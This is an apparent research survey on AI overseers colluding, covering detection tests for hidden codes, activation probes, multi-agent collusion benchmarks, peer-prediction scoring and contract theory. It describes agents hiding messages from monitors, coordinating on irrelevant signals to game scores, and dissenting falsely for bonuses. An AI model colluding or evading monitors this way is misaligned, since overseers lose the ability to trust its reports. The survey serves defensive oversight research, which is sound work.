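The message reader flagged more honest markets than markets with the code alone, because honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the messages from the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. The listening score separated markets with a code from those without one. But the scores are averages over 40 replayed turns for each type of market, and the study doesn't report how often the test would detect a single colluding pair or wrongly flag an innocent one.

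This was also an easy case because a script wrote the sender's messages, the partner had been told the code, and rewording destroyed the code. The test can't detect a code that depends on which facts the sender mentions, since the facts survive rewording. Agents that expect the test might also find ways to defeat it.

### Agents that belong to other organisations

A company can rerun its own overseers but usually not another organisation's agents. Ghanem therefore designed a detector for an auditor who sees only messages, tool calls and their timing, and perhaps only some of these. It combines five kinds of evidence:

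- how well an agent's output predicts outcomes, such as which firm wins a contract, over many runs
- whether that connection disappears when the auditor shuffles the agents' identities
- unusual word patterns
- unusual timing
- unusual sequences of tool calls

The auditor sets the alarm threshold using episodes known to be free of collusion, so that only 1% or 0.1% of them would trigger it. The 1% target requires at least 99 of these episodes, and the 0.1% target requires at least 999. The plan is to test the detector against colluders that keep changing their code to avoid it, which is a harder and more realistic test than using colluders with a fixed code.

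Nobody knows yet how well the detector works. Ghanem labels all the detection rates in the paper's results tables as placeholders for future measurements. The false-alarm rates are targets that would hold only if live episodes resembled the clean ones.

The mathematical limit already applies, and it is stricter for an auditor with a partial view. An auditor who sees a quarter of the 100 reports in the earlier example could catch at most 26% of colluding groups, down from 51%. Ghanem also expects the detector to struggle with colluders who spread a message over several sessions or communicate by choosing among true statements.

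### Colosseum's audits of cooperative teams

In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has much more information. It sees every action and message, including those on private channels, and is told the team's goal and which agents might be colluding. The teams schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or move patients and supplies between hospitals.

Colosseum measures collusion in two ways. The first uses regret, the difference between the reward an agent received and the most it could have received by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If each outside agent misses out on 3 points and each member misses out on 1, the advantage is 2. The second is a score from 0 to 5 that GPT-5.4 gives after reading the messages.

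The main experiment added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without telling them to collude. Across 19 models, the message score rose by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the increase could easily be due to chance. It rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected if the channel had no effect.

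Nakamura and colleagues describe this as unprompted collusion that mostly stays in the conversation. Some of it may be ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent uses the private channel to suggest that the two avoid duplicating work. The study reports no detection or false-alarm rates that would settle whether such cases are collusion. When three people rated 36 transcripts, their rankings correlated at 0.67 with GPT-5.4's on whether collusion occurred, and at about 0.4 on two more specific questions.

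Exposing private plans did help when agents had instructions to collude. A monitor read the private channel and posted any plans it found where the whole team could see them, and the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor could read this channel in plain language and only the other agents could not see it, so the result is only weak evidence about messages hidden from the monitor.

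### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes and generates text, can check them for signs of collusion. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Earlier studies reported almost perfect results, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the probes mostly detected something other than collusion.

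They had committees of three to eight agents, all running a Qwen model, discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. In 1,000 committees, some members had secret instructions to push the worse option. Other committees included agents that had received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The table shows how many collusion attempts each monitor caught before the vote when it was allowed false alarms in 1% of the other committees:

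| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best language model reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained by a previously published method | 6% |
| Probe also trained on agents that refused | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

The figure of 86% is misleading. When the text that the model processed included the secret instructions, this probe ranked colluders above refusers every time. After Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions, the probe did so only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had mostly learned to recognise the instructions, which would be absent if overseers began to collude by themselves.

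The last probe couldn't rely on the instructions, because all the agents in its training data had the same ones. Its 45% detection rate is therefore the more relevant figure, but the probe would still produce many false positives. If one committee in 100 colluded, then among 10,000 committees the probe would catch 45 of the 100 colluding ones and wrongly flag 99 innocent ones.

In a separate test, the researchers trained some agents to have the goal of colluding, which their prompts didn't mention. The probes identified these agents almost perfectly. This result is more encouraging, although the probes may have detected other traces of the training.

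Even a better reader can't catch all collusion from the discussion alone, because in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote.

### Same-model and mixed pairs

Unlike these detection studies, *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) measures whether copies of one model coordinate in secret more easily than different models do. One model had to describe one of ten images so that a partner could pick it out but an outside observer could not. The study tested GPT-4o, a Qwen model and Pixtral in every combination, on three collections of images.

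In some games the partner received the sender's code. In others it had to devise its own code from the same images and hope that the two matched. The observer ran on the same model as the partner but didn't know that the sender was using a code. These are the average shares of correct choices:

| | Same model as the sender | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Partner with the sender's code | 71% | 60% |
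| Partner with only its own code | 56% | 23% |
| Observer unaware of any code | 26% | 21% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Without a shared code, copies of the same model understood each other more than half the time, while mixed pairs did hardly better than an unaware observer. Differences in ability can't explain this gap, because each model counts equally as sender and as partner in both columns. Shared training therefore seems to make coordination much easier when agents haven't agreed on anything beforehand.

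Mixing models made much less difference once the partner had the code. Using different models would help the company most if the overseers also had no shared files, memory or earlier conversations through which to agree on a code. The evidence comes from a game in which older models were told to be secretive, so it shows what such models can do but not whether overseers would choose to do it.

The finding also complicates the listening test, because the outsider in that test is a copy of the partner. If a code came from shared training, the outsider might react to it as strongly as the partner does, and the score would be close to zero. Denamganaï proposes adding a second outsider from another provider. If the partner reacts more than both outsiders, it probably learned the code privately. If its copy reacts just as much but the other provider's model doesn't, the code probably came from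 the training that the partner and its copy share.

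## Peer prediction: scoring overseers by comparing their answers

The tests for hidden messages are meant to detect collusion after it has begun. The company could also try to discourage collusion by rewarding honest reports, but on live cases it doesn't know which reports are honest. Peer prediction doesn't need a known right answer, because it scores each report by how well it helps to predict other reports.

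### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme would reward an overseer whenever its verdict matches another's. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are violations, and each overseer misses 10% of violations and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless actions, with independent errors. When an overseer sees what looks like a violation, there is only an 8% chance that it is one, because harmless actions are so much more common. Another overseer will approve the same action 83% of the time. An overseer rewarded for agreement therefore maximizes its expected reward by approving everything.

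*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) solved this problem for product reviews. In its example, half of all products are good and please 85% of customers, and the other half are poor and please 45%. After one customer has a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that the next will be satisfied. If reviewers were paid for agreeing with each other, the first customer would therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

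Peer prediction pays for the prediction that a report leads to. A central system that knows these rates reads the first customer's report and works out the probability of each possible report from a second customer. The first customer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what the second customer actually reported. After a bad review, the system expects a good one next with a probability of 54%. After a good review, it expects another with a probability of 71%. The dissatisfied customer's average scores are then:

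honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false praise: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honest reporting scores better because a logarithmic score is highest, on average, when the stated probabilities match the reporter's beliefs. The customer only needs to trust the system to do this arithmetic correctly.

By the same calculation, an honest alarm from the overseers above scores only 0.02 points more than a false approval. The advantage is small because an alarm barely changes the system's prediction of the next overseer's answer. The company can multiply every score by a constant so that the advantage outweighs the effort of checking or any outside benefit from leniency, but it has to know roughly how large these are.

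Honesty is also only an equilibrium, meaning that no overseer gains by reporting dishonestly if all the others report honestly. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters might collude for higher payments, and suggest choosing the second rater at random after all the reports are in. If each payment comes out of another rater's account, the raters can't all gain at once. The system can also call in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious.

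Peer prediction also has a problem when a rater has separate information about what the next rater will say, as when subordinates tell a manager what the manager wants to hear. The rater can use that information to improve the prediction, and no scoring rule can then extract only the rater's own opinion. Overseers that are copies of one model may know a great deal about what the others will say.

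### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. Their version doesn't need a table of known rates, because a language model estimates the probabilities. Several participants answer the same question, and the algorithm assigns three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer is being scored.
- The target is another participant, whose answer has to be predicted.
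- The expert is a separate model that makes the prediction. Despite its name, it can be much weaker than the participants.

The expert first estimates the probability of the target's answer from the question alone. It then reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again. The source earns

ln(probability with the source's answer) − ln(probability without it)

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25. An honest source that raises this to 0.75 earns ln(0.75/0.25) = +1.10, while a misleading source that lowers it from 0.25 to 0.10 earns ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92.

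The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages the results. Participants earn nothing when their answer is the target, but they don't know which role their answer will have. The algorithm can also score experts for accurate probabilities, although this wasn't necessary in the experiments.

The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning. To make the prediction possible, Qiu and colleagues showed the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers. They then measured the probability the expert assigned to each word of the target's actual answer to the new question.

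The method assumes that a well-informed source can help predict a less informed target. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong usually can't help predict the right solution.

### Two guarantees and what they assume

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first applies when all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

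The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Distorting the source's answer without adding new information can't increase the mutual information, a result called the data processing inequality.

Models that learned from different data won't share the same beliefs, so the second theorem drops that assumption. It requires instead that the beliefs of participants and experts come from one common distribution and differ only within limits. With a large enough pool, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie designed to exploit one expert's beliefs won't work on the rest. The theorem asks for at least this many participants, and as many experts:

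16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be linked, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, and A is the number of possible answers. ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For yes-or-no verdicts with I₀ = 1, L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,310 participants and 1,310 experts. The company's panel of three is far too small for the guarantee to apply, so the second theorem only explains why variety should help.

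### Results with small experts

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the model, one of them told to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method did better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

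A separate comparison tested how well each method's scores could be used to tell honest models' answers from deceptive models' answers. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked at a size ratio of more than 100, and generally improved as the size gap widened.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak juror relies on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and misleading testimony does a lot of damage.

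But telling honest answers from deceptive ones isn't the same as telling right from wrong. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
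| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These figures look low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by subject, the correlation for peer prediction rose to 0.50. Still, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. A company with a capable, trustworthy judge would do better to have it judge answers directly than to use peer prediction.

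Size alone doesn't identify a good expert either. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest version scored higher on 77% of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still requires some known answers.

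Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a database transfer was legitimate depends on context and the company's rules, so the results in mathematics may be a poor guide to how the method would work for overseers judging such transfers.

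### When most participants deceive

The scores might reward whatever most participants say. Qiu and colleagues tested this by using participants from different model families and, separately, equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. In both cases, small experts distinguished honest from deceptive participants better than large experts did. The pattern also held for a model that had not been told to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

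The researchers then varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the only expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher, so training on these scores would have taught the honest participants to lie.

A much smaller expert, SmolLM with 360 million parameters, did better. Honest participants scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also recalculated the scores with one participant switching between honesty and deception and the others unchanged. By this measure, honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers. So a lone honest participant could have reason to stay honest even when the deceivers were scoring well.

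This is encouraging but limited evidence about collusion. The deceivers followed instructions to write false, convincing answers, but they didn't coordinate their lies. Participants that agreed on the same false answer would predict one another better, and two of them would be a majority in a panel of three. The first theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each answer depends only on the participant's own information. Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research.

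### Agreeing on something easier than the truth

Colluders can coordinate their answers without exchanging messages if they can all see the same irrelevant feature of the work they are judging. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this in classes where students grade each other's essays. A student can judge an essay carefully, or glance at its length and grammar. If everyone else grades by grammar, careful grading scores lower because it predicts the other grades less well. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't contain the information the principal wants.

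To see how well this can pay, suppose half the cases are violations and two overseers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of cases. Before reading the source's verdict, the expert gives either verdict from the target a probability of 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.82 to the same verdict and 0.18 to the opposite one. If a is the share of cases on which they agree, the source's average score is

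a × ln(2a) + (1−a) × ln(2(1−a))

which comes to 0.22 at a = 0.82. Now suppose both overseers ignore the evidence and approve every even-numbered case. They always agree, so each earns ln 2, or 0.69. They have tripled their scores without checking anything.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only the participants' reports and doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish agreement due to quality from agreement due to something else. Their first theorem shows that, for any such scheme, honesty isn't the best equilibrium for everyone in some situation. The second accounts for the effort of looking carefully, and shows that everyone can then be strictly better off relying on the signal that takes little effort to observe.

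Better scoring rules can remove the crudest version of the problem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several different models to check a generator's answers. They criticise an earlier method that rewarded a generator and a single checker for agreeing, because the checker could earn more by confirming a false answer. In their own method, each pair of checkers receives a score based on a batch of verdicts:

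both approve × both object − (only the first approves × only the second approves)

For 100 cases, the honest pair in the example above would score 41 × 41 − 9 × 9 = 1,600. If either checker approved everything, the pair would score zero. The full payment multiplies the scores from two separate batches. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this makes honesty each checker's best strategy whatever the others do. They also report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods.

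But the proof covers only checkers that each have a single private judgement and decide how to report it. The pair that approves even-numbered cases would score 50 × 50 = 2,500, so this method doesn't protect against a shared irrelevant signal either.

### Spot checks and predictions about careless overseers

Gao and colleagues suggest spending more effort on trusted checks. In their preferred scheme, somebody trustworthy reviews a random sample of cases and rewards each participant for agreeing with the trusted result. On all other cases, everyone earns a fixed amount. If p is the chance of a check, careful work pays when

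p × (extra reward for careful work on a checked case) ≥ cost of careful work

If careful work earns 5 more points on a checked case and takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point, the company has to check at least 20% of cases.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for every existing scheme they knew of that adds peer prediction to the unchecked cases, making honesty the best equilibrium for everyone takes at least as many spot checks as the fixed payment does. With a fixed payment, each overseer can decide to be honest regardless of what the others do. With peer prediction, an overseer that abandons a shared shortcut loses the points it was earning from agreement, so the spot checks have to make up for that loss too.

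The result assumes that a participant can't tell which cases will be checked. An overseer that recognises planted violations could be careful only on those.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes a different method. Its example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still answer "Florida" if paid for matching other people. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that a well-informed person also knows what less informed people will say. Their method therefore asks participants for their own answer and a prediction of the careless answer, and pays more for information that is harder to obtain.

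An overseer that has read the full logs could likewise report a violation and predict that anyone who read only the label would call it a routine backup. This works if the overseers can be ranked from less to more informed. It works poorly if one reads the commands and another reads the network traffic, because each has information the other lacks. Whoever runs the scheme also has to know the ranking in advance or learn it from many cases.

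A company can also reward overseers for the evidence behind a verdict. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a game much like Cahyono's, where approving work without the required log was usually rewarded. When training rewarded approval only if the log had arrived, the share of episodes in which both agents approved without it fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. This training removes a similar incentive to give the expected verdict without looking, although it isn't peer prediction.

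### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced the expert's probabilities with a simpler question. Their method shows a language model two reports and asks whether they seem to describe the same source. Some pairs really do, while others are reports on different sources that the researchers have paired at random. The score is

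share of real pairs recognised + share of random pairs rejected − 1

If the model recognises 80% of real pairs and rejects 90% of random ones, the score is 0.7, while guessing scores zero. The score is a lower bound on a form of mutual information, so the data processing inequality applies again, and leaving out or distorting facts makes the reports harder to match. The method needs only the model's answers, whereas Qiu's needs its probabilities.

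Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports, some faithfully and others under instructions to manipulate facts or make little effort. It also served as the matching model and as an ordinary judge of quality.

They then tampered with summaries of Reddit posts in four ways that left the content unchanged. The table shows the chance that a pair of faithful summaries scored higher than a pair in which one was manipulated or careless, where guessing gives 0.50:

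| Tampering | "Same source?" | Judge that sees the original post | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing capital letters | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Adding formatting tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Adding a fixed string of characters | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserting markers at intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Without tampering, the new method scored 0.77 and the judge with the original post scored 0.66. The same model answered both, so the wording of the question mattered. But the advantage over a judge that can see the original may not hold for better models. In a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a different statistic, that judge separated good reports from bad ones more clearly than the new method did.

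All four kinds of tampering slightly raised the new method's average score, because they added patterns that the reports had in common. The data processing inequality doesn't cover this, because it applies to an agent that only reworks what it knows, without a shared source of randomness or extra overlap with other reports. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test agents that deliberately add overlapping details.

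A false report can score nearly as well as an honest one because the two can share plenty of accurate detail. Among reviews of scientific papers, faithful reviews scored 0.901 and reviews that misrepresented the results scored 0.893. News summaries that added a conspiracy theory scored 0.62, and summaries written by people scored 0.64. An overseer could describe a database transfer accurately, conclude falsely that it was authorised, and still score almost as well as an honest overseer. The company would have to score the conclusion separately from the description.

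### Why extra disagreement weakens the method

Peer prediction requires reports to be related to each other. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI-assisted research in economic theory, describes an attempt to elicit honest grades that failed because each grader's score didn't depend statistically on what that grader had observed. A grader then scores at least as well by always giving the same grade as by grading honestly.

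The relationship also has to come from the truth. Return to the two overseers with 90% accuracy, where half the cases are violations. The formula for the average score gives:

| The two overseers | Disagreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, identical errors | 0% | 0.69 |
| Honest, error correlation of 0.5 | 9% | 0.39 |
| Honest, independent errors | 18% | 0.22 |
| Independent errors, but one reverses its verdict on a random 20% of cases | 31% | 0.08 |
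| The same, but on a random 50% of cases | 50% | 0 |

The last two rows show what happens if the company rewards an overseer for disagreeing. An overseer that dissents falsely lowers both its own peer prediction score and that of the honest overseer it is paired with. If it reverses half its verdicts at random, neither overseer's reports help predict the other's, and the honest overseer has no reason to check carefully. If the company rewards both disagreement and prediction, the two incentives conflict.

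The first two rows show the opposite problem. Overseers that share blind spots earn more than equally accurate ones with independent errors, because their mistakes also help predict one another. If the company chose overseers by these scores, it could therefore fill the panel with near-copies. It could detect this by measuring error correlation on cases with known answers, but not from peer prediction scores alone.

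An overseer that always reverses its verdict can also score as high as an honest one. The two would disagree on 82% of cases, but an expert that had learned the pattern could predict one's verdicts from the other's just as well. The company needs some cases with known answers to tell which one is honest.

Diversity of models and evidence can still help if it makes the overseers' errors independent while leaving each able to detect the violation. But if one overseer reads the commands and another reads the network traffic, their reports will be unrelated when a data transfer leaves no trace in the traffic. Peer prediction then can't reward either overseer for being right.

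Robertson and Koyejo's results on ten tasks also suggest that the methods separate good reports from bad ones best when the reports vary moderately. When reports were nearly identical, there was little to distinguish, and when they varied too much, the differences were mostly noise. Robertson and Koyejo had predicted a steady decline and noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs testing on other tasks, including oversight.

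## Contracts for monitors who could collude

The guarantees of peer prediction, a way of scoring reports, mostly assume that the overseers don't collude. Economists have also studied contracts for supervisors who might. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this kind of theory to systems of language models. It argues that a model with its own objective, private information and an awareness of oversight has a rational motive to hide what it does. Contracts can change that motive only in overseers that respond to rewards, during training or later.

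### When a reward beats a bribe

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can't see the faults, so a supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many faulty parts it found.

If the principal can see every payment, a flat wage is enough to get honest reports, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. Idowu and colleagues similarly recommend that AI overseers have no stake in the reward of the agents they watch. But a supervisor on a flat wage also loses nothing by lying, so even a small bribe is enough to get a false report. If the worker can pay the supervisor in secret, they can choose whichever report brings in the most money and split the proceeds. In Tirole's example, the supervisor is then useless, so the principal wouldn't hire one.

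Bribes can take forms other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own workshops. An AI overseer might be bribed with a favourable review of its own work.

The principal can compete with the bribe if a report has to include evidence that the supervisor can hide but not invent, which is the case Tirole emphasised in the version published in 1986. Suppose a report would cost the agent L, and each point the agent gives up is worth k points to the supervisor. The agent can then offer the supervisor at most k × L, so a reward w for reporting beats the bribe when

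w > k × L

If the agent would lose 20 points by being reported and half of any bribe is wasted in the transfer, the overseer's reward for reporting has to exceed 10 points, the most it could receive as a bribe. Without checkable evidence, the same reward would give overseers a reason to invent violations.

Adding overseers lowers the reward each one needs if a single report is enough to stop the agent. The agent then has to bribe everyone who saw the violation, so with three witnesses, a reward above 3.3 each is enough. But if two of the three have a blind spot for this violation, the agent only needs to bribe the third, and the necessary reward goes back up to 10. Reducing correlated failure therefore also makes bribery more expensive.

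An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. The principal has more reason to worry about an overseer that reads millions of tokens of logs, because skipping the work saves the overseer a lot of effort and means it has no evidence to hide.

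Tirole's theory may also explain some features of large organisations that otherwise look wasteful. Long relationships help people enforce secret deals, which may be why governments move civil servants between posts. Impersonal rules give supervisors less discretion, so they have fewer favours to sell. The company could rotate its overseers too, although the code-checking experiments described earlier suggest that newcomers soon learn to approve each other's work if they are still rewarded for doing so.

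### Using what two agents know about each other

A principal with two agents can use each one's report to check the other's. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't. They identified the conditions under which the seller can design an auction that earns as much as if the seller knew exactly what every bidder was willing to pay. Even a slight correlation between the bidders' private information can be enough.

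A simplified example shows how this works. A seller offers software licences to two companies. Each values a licence at 10 or 6, with equal probability, and the two values match 60% of the time. If the seller simply charges 6, a company with a value of 10 keeps a gain of 4. The seller instead charges 10 to a company that claims a value of 10, and makes the price for a company that claims 6 depend on the other company's claim:

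- If the other company also claims 6, the seller gives away the licence and pays the company 2.
- If the other company claims 10, the company pays 18.

A company that values the licence at 6 and says so expects to pay 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 18 = 6. One that values it at 10 but claims 6 expects to pay 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 18 = 10, so it gains nothing by lying. The seller collects the full value from both.

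The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If the values match only 51% of the time, a company that claims 6 must receive 92 when the claims match and pay 108 when they don't. At 50% the method fails, because a company's own value no longer affects what it expects the other to claim.

Companies that can't afford to lose 108, or that dislike risk, won't accept such a contract. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits an earlier paper with showing that full extraction fails in both cases, and adds that it fails when payments depend only on the bids. Heifetz and Neeman's *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) shows that the claim that the method nearly always works depends on a special assumption about beliefs. The example makes this assumption, because a company's expectations about its rival reveal its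 own value. If some companies with a value of 10 had the same expectations as those with a value of 6, no bet could separate them.

### What side agreements change

Collusion is a more direct threat, because the bets that make it unprofitable for one company to lie alone also make it very profitable for both to lie together. Suppose both companies value the licence at 10 but claim 6. Each gets a licence worth 10 and a payment of 2, instead of a net gain of zero. With a 51% match, each would receive 92 and the licence. The companies don't need to talk, because one that expects the other always to claim 6 does best by claiming 6 itself.

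*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) works out the best contract when agents can make side agreements. In the model, a government decides how large a public project to build and how much to tax two people who would benefit from it. Each person values the project either highly or moderately, and the government doesn't know which. The two can hire a go-between to coordinate their claims and arrange payments between them, but neither can prove their true value to the other.

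| Correlation between the two people's values | No side agreements | Side agreements possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | People who value the project highly keep some gain | The same |
| Weak and positive | The government reaches its ideal outcome | They keep some gain, and the project is usually too small |
| Almost perfect | The government reaches its ideal outcome | The government comes close to its ideal |

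Correlation therefore no longer lets the government get the truth without leaving the two people some gain. At zero correlation, collusion doesn't make the government worse off, because it can design the taxes so that the two people gain nothing by lying together. But it has to leave them some gain even when they can't collude. As a weak correlation grows, preventing collusion starts to affect the outcome. The government can't use extreme penalties and rewards, because the two people would coordinate their claims to avoid the penalties and collect the rewards.

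When the correlation is almost perfect, honest people rarely make different claims, so the government loses little by canceling the project whenever the claims differ. Laffont and Martimort combine this with a contract that gives a person who values the project highly a modest gain when the claims match and a large loss when they don't. For example, if the values match 99% of the time, a gain of 1 when they match and a loss of 98 when they don't give an average gain of only 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01.

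Two people who value the project differently would like to cover up the mismatch, but the go-between first has to learn their true values. If the go-between covers up every mismatch, a person who values the project highly can tell it that they value the project only moderately, without risking the penalty. Preventing that lie costs the pair more than the cover-up would save.

The result holds only if the two people can't prove their values to each other. If they can, the government's best contract uses much less of what they know. The government then builds the same reduced project whether one or both of them claim a moderate value, and the outcome isn't close to the ideal even when their values are almost perfectly correlated.

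This assumption may be optimistic for AI overseers. Two overseers that read the same log each know what the other has seen, and copies of a model may be able to predict each other's verdicts. Giving overseers separate evidence, or running them on different models, could make potential colluders less certain of what the others have seen or how they will judge it. This is a reason to use diverse overseers even when diversity doesn't reduce shared errors.

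In a later variant, the near-perfect result fails for a different reason. The two agents buy ordinary goods, which they can trade with each other, unlike two people who share a public project. They can make matching claims and then give the goods to whichever of them values them more, so they gain more from a cover-up. The seller then falls short of the ideal even when the buyers' values are almost perfectly correlated. *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments* (Meng and Tian, 2014) finds that with two buyers and correlated values, preventing coordinated claims already has a cost, and trade between the buyers adds to it.

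Limits on penalties can reverse the conclusion about collusion. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, considers two divisions of a firm that make complementary parts, where each division alone knows its own costs. A division can quit before taking a loss, so the owner can't use large fines and has to leave the divisions some gain. But collusion then costs the owner nothing more, however correlated the divisions' costs are, again because the divisions can't trust what they tell each other. Less extreme rewards also leave them less to gain from coordinating. For a company whose overseers have little to lose, this model may be a better guide than contracts with enormous bets.

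### Correlated information is not correlated error

These models don't support using overseers that make the same mistakes. In the models, the correlation is between things people know about themselves, such as how much they value a project, whereas overseers report on a fact outside themselves and can both be wrong about it.

Overseers can have strongly correlated information even when their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose half of all cases are violations, and two overseers are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 98% of cases, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.96. A contract that stops the agent whenever they disagree would interrupt only 2% of cases. With 90% accuracy, it would interrupt 18%, which is no longer a minor disruption.

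Near-perfect correlation between overseers helps the company only if it comes from accuracy. Two overseers with identical blind spots also agree, so the same contract would pay them in full even if both missed the violation.

### A bonus for disagreement

The company might instead reward its overseers for disagreeing, hoping to keep them diverse. As with the game-playing agents, the reward can produce disagreement that reflects no real difference between them.

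Suppose an overseer earns 10 points for a correct verdict, but only when the company checks the case, which it does 5% of the time. A correct verdict is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. Two overseers examine an action and both conclude, with certainty, that it is harmless. If one of them reports a violation anyway, it gives up 0.5 points. With a bonus of b for the overseer that dissents, false dissent pays when

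b > 0.5

If both overseers receive the bonus whenever their verdicts differ, a single false verdict brings the pair 2b and still costs only 0.5. A pair that shares its gains therefore profits when

2b > 0.5, or b > 0.25

The two overseers don't need a way to transfer points, because they can take turns lying. Over two cases, each collects two bonuses and gives up 0.5 once.

Uncertainty lowers both thresholds. An overseer that is right with probability q loses only 0.5 × (2q − 1) by reversing its verdict, because the reversed verdict might turn out to be correct. The table assumes that the overseers know they have reached the same verdict, and that q is the chance that this verdict is right:

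| Chance that the shared verdict is right | One overseer gains if its bonus exceeds | A sharing pair gains if each bonus exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

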